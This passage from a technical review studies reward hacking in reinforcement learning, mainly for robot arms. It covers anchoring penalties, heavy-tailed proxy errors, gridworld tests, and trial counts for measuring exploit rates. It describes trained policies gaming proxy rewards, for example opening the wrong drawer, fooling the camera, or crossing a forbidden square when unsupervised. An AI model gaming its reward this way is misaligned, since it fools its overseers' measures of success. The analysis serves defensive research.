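The ordinary KL penalty prevented the collapse in every environment, but in the pandemic and glucose tasks the result was close to the base policy and not a worthwhile improvement on it. A penalty that compared states as well as actions allowed real gains, especially for glucose, where slightly lower insulin doses at each step add up to dangerous glucose levels. For the language model, the two penalties are equivalent because each response counts as a single action.

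These conditions favour an anchor, because the exploits led to states the base policy seldom reached. Human drivers, for example, rarely stop indefinitely on an on-ramp. Laidlaw and colleagues also report each penalty at its best weight, selected using the true reward. An engineer with only the proxy couldn't select the weight this way, and a poorly chosen one could perform much worse.

Comparing states is also harder to implement because it requires a second network that learns to tell the two policies' experience apart. On a robot with cameras, this network would have to work from images.

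### Reward errors without an upper limit

A KL penalty can fail even against rare exploits if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed. This means that the probability of an error larger than $x$ falls more slowly than any exponential as $x$ grows. Suppose this probability is $1/x^3$ under the base policy, for $x \geq 1$, and the errors are unrelated to the true reward. An error above one million then has a probability of $10^{-18}$.

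A policy that produces such errors in one attempt out of 1,000 is only about 0.03 nats from the base policy, but it gains at least about 1,000 in average proxy reward, with no gain in true reward. This gain exceeds the KL penalty at any weight below about 30,000, and at any higher weight, even larger errors would outweigh the penalty. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, 0.03 nats would allow a gain of only about 0.2. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) gives the general argument.

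A χ² penalty with a large enough weight rules out this exploit because these errors have finite variance. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the proxy's average can rise by at most its standard deviation times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$.

The problem can't arise with Robometer or RoboReward-8B as Luo and colleagues used them, since their rewards lie between 0 and 1. It could arise with a hand-written reward based on speed or force if a simulator glitch sometimes produced enormous values, but capping the reward would prevent that. Training also can't reinforce an exploit until the robot finds it, and a robot won't stumble on an event with a probability of $10^{-18}$.

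### Exploits that are neither common nor very rare

A tight anchor helps most against an exploit that the base policy almost never uses, provided the reward has an upper limit. If the base policy already uses the exploit regularly, tightening the anchor only slows the exploit's growth, and the engineer has to correct the reward.

Ackermann and colleagues suggest replacing the anchor with a penalty on the size of the policy's gradient. They argue that exploits often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a slight change in behaviour greatly changes the score. The gradient penalty worked better than a KL penalty in their language-model experiments. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover broad regions where the proxy is wrong. Pulling the wrong drawer is probably in such a region, because many slightly different pulls would earn a high score.

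Exploits of intermediate frequency are harder to guard against. If the base policy commits one in every 1,000 attempts, the 512 test runs before training have a 60% chance of missing it. If that exploit earned a perfect score in the earlier drawer example, it would become more common than success once the KL weight fell below about 0.07, compared with 0.03 for the one-in-a-million exploit. An engineer who loosens the anchor to let the robot improve would encounter this exploit before the rarer one.

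## Can improvement and exploit-resistance be measured together?

When the reward is a proxy, the anchor weight has to be low enough to let the robot improve and high enough to keep it from exploiting the reward. Sometimes no weight does both, depending on how much proxy reward the improved and exploitative behaviours each earn and how far each is from the base policy.

### When no weight works

Compare three policies: the base policy $F$, the policy $O$ that the designers want, and a policy $H$ that exploits the proxy. In this section only, let $J$ be a policy's return under the proxy. Let $D$ be its distance from the base policy. With anchor weight $\lambda$, training favours the policy with the highest $J - \lambda D$. The base policy's own distance is zero, so $O$ beats $F$ only if

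$$\lambda < \frac{J_O - J_F}{D_O}.$$

If the exploiting policy is further away than the desired one, $O$ beats $H$ only if

$$\lambda > \frac{J_H - J_O}{D_H - D_O}.$$

Suppose that the base policy earns 0.3, the desired policy 0.7 and the exploiting policy 0.9, and that the desired policy is 2 nats from the base policy. If the exploiting policy is 5 nats from the base policy, any weight between 0.067 and 0.2 ranks the desired policy first. If it is only 2.5 nats away, no weight does, because the weight would have to be both below 0.2 and above 0.4. The table shows which policy comes first at three weights.

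| Weight $\lambda$ | Exploit 5 nats away | Exploit 2.5 nats away |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | Base | Base |
| 0.1 | Desired | Exploiting |
| 0.05 | Exploiting | Exploiting |

The two inequalities are compatible only if

$$\frac{J_O - J_F}{D_O} > \frac{J_H - J_F}{D_H},$$

so the desired policy must gain more proxy reward per nat than the exploiting one. In the example it gains 0.2 per nat. The exploit gains 0.12 per nat at the longer distance and 0.24 at the shorter one. In the second case, an engineer who gradually lowers the weight goes straight from the base policy to the exploit. If the exploit earns more proxy reward and is also closer than the desired policy, no weight works.

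Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee a good result, because training can also reach policies that mix desired and exploiting behaviour. For the drawer robot, always opening the right drawer is 1.76 nats from the base policy and averages a Robometer reward of 0.64. Always opening the wrong one is 1.96 nats away and averages 0.61, while the base policy averages 0.32. At any weight below 0.18, the right-drawer policy therefore ranks first of the three. But under the reweighting formula, the best policy overall at a weight of 0.1 opens the wrong drawer in 37% of attempts.

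### The gridworld test

Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, checked the condition in four gridworlds, simple simulated tasks in which an agent moves between squares, each with a known flaw in its reward. They wanted to know whether an anchor could do the same job as their proposed method, which doesn't need one. Their method trains one copy of the agent with a new experience and one without, and keeps the experience unless the copy trained with it scores lower under the agent's current value estimates.

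The test had four steps:

1. Train a base policy in a version of the task without the exploit, an exploiting policy on the flawed reward, and a desired policy on the true reward.
2. Turn each policy's action values into probabilities, either by making higher-valued actions more likely (softmax) or by taking the best action except for a 5% chance of a random one (ε-greedy).
3. Run each policy 1,000 times to estimate its return under the flawed reward and the share of time it spends in each state and action.
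4. Check whether any positive weight ranks the desired policy above both others.

They repeated this for ten training seeds, measuring distance by KL divergence and by the square root of the χ² divergence. Both measures compare states as well as actions, like the penalties of Laidlaw and colleagues. The table gives the percentage of seeds that had a workable weight.

| Action probabilities | Distance | Box Moving | Absent Supervisor | Tomato Watering | Rocks and Diamonds |
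|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Softmax | KL | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| ε-greedy | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ | 60 | 40 | 30 | 0 |
| ε-greedy | KL | 40 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Only 42 of the 160 checks found a workable weight, and the weight could differ from seed to seed. (The appendix prints the lower limit on the weight with its sign reversed. The inequality it comes from is correct, but the text doesn't settle which version the calculation used.)

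The amount of reward the exploit adds probably explains much of the pattern. In Rocks and Diamonds, a diamond gives a reward of 1 per step and a rock gives −1, but flipping a switch raises the observed reward for a rock to 10. The base policy had already practised collecting diamonds, so switching to the desired policy could add little reward, while the exploit could add a lot. In Absent Supervisor, the exploit only shortens the path by crossing a forbidden square when nobody is watching.

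However, changing how action values were converted into probabilities lowered the Absent Supervisor result from 100% to about 50% and raised the Box Moving result from 0% to about 50%. The percentages therefore depend on these policies as much as on the tasks.

The inequalities still hold for robots, but we can learn little from the percentages. Visual rewards such as Robometer can't exceed 1, and real success already scores 0.64, so an exploit can't earn ten times as much. The test also included only one desired policy and no agent trained with the penalty. A policy can improve on the base policy without matching the best one, as Laidlaw and colleagues' anchored policies did on a similar tomato-watering task.

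Luo and colleagues' drawer experiment gives enough numbers to apply the condition to a simulated robot arm. Eight training runs on Robometer raised its average score by 0.124 and ended 2.46 nats per decision from the base policy. Eight runs on true completion raised the score by 0.067 and ended 2.33 nats away. The completion-trained policies would rank above the base policy only if the weight were below 0.03 per nat, and above the Robometer-trained policies only if it were above about 0.4.

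No penalty weight both allows the improvement and prevents the exploit. Such a weight would exist only if the Robometer-trained policies were more than 4.3 nats from the base policy. Both types of policy were trained without a penalty, and both moved far from the base policy for a small gain in score. Training with a penalty might have found similar improvements closer to the base policy. The calculation shows that the problem can arise outside gridworlds, but measuring how often it does would require training runs with a penalty.

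### A design that measures both

Such an experiment would train policies on the proxy at several anchor weights, including zero and one high enough to hold the robot near the base policy. At each weight it would also train a control on the true reward, with the same base policy, algorithm and amount of practice. If $S$ is the success rate and $E$ the rate of labelled exploits, two numbers then describe each weight:

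$$\text{improvement} = S_{\text{proxy}} - S_{\text{base}}, \qquad \text{excess exploitation} = E_{\text{proxy}} - E_{\text{true}}.$$

A useful weight gives a clearly positive improvement and an excess near zero. Subtracting the control's exploit rate rather than the base policy's separates the effect of the reward from the effect of practice. In Luo and colleagues' study, training on true completion raised by 5 percentage points the share of all episodes, successful or failed, in which the robot opened the wrong drawer beyond the threshold. The engineer should still report the raw rates, because the subtraction hides any bad behaviour that the "true" reward also fails to penalise.

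Success alone is misleading because successful episodes can contain exploits. The eight Robometer runs raised success by 10 points, but in about half of those additional successes the robot had also opened the wrong drawer. With true completion, success rose by 14.5 points, and the robot had also opened the wrong drawer in about a quarter of the additional successes.

The proxy score has the opposite problem, since policies that exploit it can score as well as policies that don't. Training on the unmodified Robometer score raised it by 0.137 in the first five runs, and training on the version with the other objects put back raised the unmodified score by 0.127. But only training on the unmodified score made wrong-drawer failures much more common.

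A better policy can even score lower on the proxy. In four stacking runs, Luo and colleagues trained a selector on true success and tracked LIV, a reward that measures how well the final image matches the instruction. In one run, successes rose from 20 to 63 out of 64 while the LIV score fell slightly, so choosing policies by LIV would have meant rejecting the better one.

Completion time matters because when a base policy already succeeds, the only improvement left may be to work faster than the operators it learned from. Averaging time over successful attempts alone can mislead. If a robot takes 5 seconds from easy starting positions and 15 from hard ones, it averages 10 seconds over an equal mix. A robot that is just as fast from easy positions but fails from every hard one averages 5 seconds, so it looks twice as fast. Counting each failure as taking the full time limit prevents this.

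The demonstrator also needs a score. Operators should attempt the task from the same starting positions as the robot, and every attempt should be kept.

Studies should also measure each trained policy's KL divergence from the original clone. This distance is easier to compare across tasks than the anchoring weight, which depends on the reward's units, as long as the study specifies whether the distance is per decision or per episode.

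Finally, the exploit rate depends on what counts as an exploit. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures in language models, recommends that studies report the unit of analysis, the number of independent runs, the rule for judging an exploit, and whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed. It also advises against pooling different mechanisms into one rate. Robot studies should count opening the wrong drawer and fooling the camera separately, because an anchor may suppress one but not the other. Luo and colleagues varied the threshold for a wrong-drawer failure from 5 to 50 mm, and the difference between the rewards remained.

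### Exploits nobody labelled

A labelled exploit rate includes only the exploits that someone anticipated. If the labels cover using the wrong drawer but not moving in a way that fools the camera, a policy that switches from the first exploit to the second appears safer than before.

Scoring errors are a bigger problem for a training reward than for a reward that only ranks finished policies. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) explain in *No Free Checker* that errors tend to average out when candidates come from a process that can't see the score. Training searches for behaviour that scores well, so one rare region of false high scores can make the reward unusable.

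A partial remedy is to count every failed attempt that gets a high proxy score, whatever the robot did. Luo and colleagues report such a measure for Robometer, with a threshold of 0.5. The measure requires a reliable success label but no list of exploits. It misses exploits in successful episodes, so the simulator should also log every unnamed object that moved.

Engineers can also look for exploits deliberately. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a method for language models in which one policy searches a frozen reward model for weaknesses while a second network learns to detect answers that exploit them. For a robot, the zero-weight run in the design above can serve as the search. Engineers would watch its highest-scoring episodes, label any new exploit, and count how often it occurs in all the anchored runs.

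A short review of the highest-scoring episodes may be enough to find a common exploit, even one the reviewer hadn't anticipated. When Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 drawer episodes by Robometer score, 13 of the top 16 were wrong-drawer failures.

A review that finds nothing is weaker evidence. Under the Wilson interval, a standard method for estimating proportions from few trials, zero exploits in $n$ trials is compatible with a true rate of up to

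$$\frac{z^2}{n+z^2}, \qquad z = 1.96.$$

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses this interval for success rates over ten independent attempts to generate and train a robot policy. The upper limit is 28% with ten trials, 3.1% with 120 and 0.7% with 512, assuming the reviewer would recognise the exploit.

### Which studies report both?

Among the studies discussed so far, Luo and colleagues' comes closest to this design for robot manipulation. They report success, labelled exploits, proxy score and KL divergence together, and include a control trained on the true reward, but they didn't compare anchor weights. Laidlaw and colleagues did, but measured exploitation only through its effect on the true reward.

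| Study | Anchor weights compared | Flawed reward | Labelled exploit rate | Control trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Four or more | No | No | Not needed |
| Laidlaw and colleagues | Several | Yes | No | In four of five environments |
| Opryshko and colleagues | By calculation only | Yes | No | Yes |
| Luo and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Opryshko and colleagues also trained simulated robots, including an arm and two runners, with false bonuses added to their rewards, and plotted true performance beside observed reward over ten seeds. Agents trained with their method had true performance comparable to agents trained on the true reward, while a policy frozen after its initial training did much worse. This is good evidence that improvement and exploit-resistance can coexist, though the method doesn't use an anchor. It also needs initial data free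 of exploits. The drawer robot's base policy opened the wrong drawer in 14% of its attempts, so its data would need filtering first.

### How many trials?

To compare exploit rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ with a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, each policy needs about

$$n = \frac{\Big(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\Big)^2}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

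independent trials, where $\bar p$ is the average of the two rates. Detecting a rise from 10% to 24%, about the gap in Luo and colleagues' hardware test, takes about 110 trials per policy. A rise from 10% to 15% takes about 690. For success rates, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives 356 trials per policy to tell 60% from 70%.

Most robot studies run far fewer trials, usually 10 to 60 according to *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026), and often don't report statistical validity. Luo and colleagues' first hardware test had 40 trials per policy. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5% after Robometer training, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. Reliably detecting a difference of that size would have taken about 146 trials per policy.

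*RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 episodes per task to resolve differences below 10 percentage points. With 100 episodes, a single success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points. On one task, 100 episodes per policy would distinguish a 60% success rate from a 70% one only about a third of the time. The recommendation is more reasonable when a study pools many tasks.

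A small study can miss a real rise in a policy's exploit rate, so finding no significant rise doesn't show that the policy resists exploitation. The engineer should choose the largest acceptable rise in advance and check that the whole confidence interval for the rise lies below it. If both policies have a true exploit rate of 10% and the largest acceptable rise is 5 percentage points, a 95% interval has an 80% chance of passing with about 565 trials per policy.

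Testing both policies from the same starting positions can reduce the number of trials. The analysis then depends on the pairs in which only one policy exploits. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), 57 matched pairs can separate policies 20 points apart. With independent trials, separating rates of 40% and 60% would require about 97 trials per policy. In Luo and colleagues' larger hardware test, only the Robometer policy had a wrong-drawer failure in 26 rounds, and only the control had one in 9. A difference this large would arise by chance about 0.6% of the time.

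Snyder and colleagues also offer a way to stop early without inflating the error rate. Their test keeps a running score that starts at 1. After each pair of trials, it multiplies the score by

$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0),$$

where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the two policies' results, between 0 and 1, and $\xi$ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier pairs. If the first policy's average is no higher than the second's, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the evaluator can stop when it does.

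In a test for exploits, each result is 1 if the robot exploits and 0 otherwise. With $\xi$ fixed in advance at 0.5, the 26 and 9 unmatched rounds would give a score of $1.5^{26} \times 0.5^{9} \approx 74$, well past 20. Snyder and colleagues report needing up to 70% fewer trials than tests with a fixed number of trials. The reduction is larger when results are graded, for example by how far the wrong drawer moved, instead of recorded as yes or no.

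### Variation between training runs

All these counts assume independent trials, but repeated trials of one trained policy all depend on what the policy happened to learn in that training run. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of industrial robot tasks, has a similar problem because each job in a run depends on the state left by earlier jobs. It advises treating each run as the statistical unit or accounting for the dependence, and warns that the usual corrections can be unreliable with few runs.

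Among Luo and colleagues' eight Robometer runs in simulation, the increase in wrong-drawer failures ranged from 7.4 to 13.5 points, with a standard deviation of about 2. Some of this variation is noise from testing each policy on only 512 episodes. The table shows how many trials it would take to detect a rise from 10% to 15% if the true exploit rates varied between runs by the full 2 points.

| Training runs per reward | Trials per reward |
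|---|---|
| 3 | 4,200 |
| 4 | 1,800 |
| 8 | 1,000 |

More training runs therefore help much more than more trials of the same few policies. With three runs per reward, a permutation test also can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, even if every proxy-trained run exploits more than every control. The test compares the observed difference with the difference under every other way of dividing the runs between the two rewards, and there are only 20 divisions in total. With four runs per reward, the p-value can fall to 0.03.

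Testing several weights also increases the chance of a false alarm. With five independent comparisons at the 5% level, that chance is 23%. Requiring 1% significance for each comparison brings it down to about 5%, but with eight runs per reward and the same variation between runs, this requires about 1,900 trials per reward instead of 1,000.

A sweep of five weights, with eight runs on the proxy and eight on the true reward at each, requires 80 training runs. At 5,040 episodes per run, as in the drawer study, the sweep would take about 400,000 training episodes. Testing would add 10,000 episodes, or about 19,000 at the stricter significance level, which would take little extra computing time in simulation. On a real robot, 10,000 one-minute trials would take a week of continuous operation. Engineers could instead run the sweep in simulation and use the robot to test only the base policy, the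 policies trained at the chosen weight and their controls. With 120 hardware trials per group, they could detect a large rise in exploits but would probably miss a rise of 5 points.
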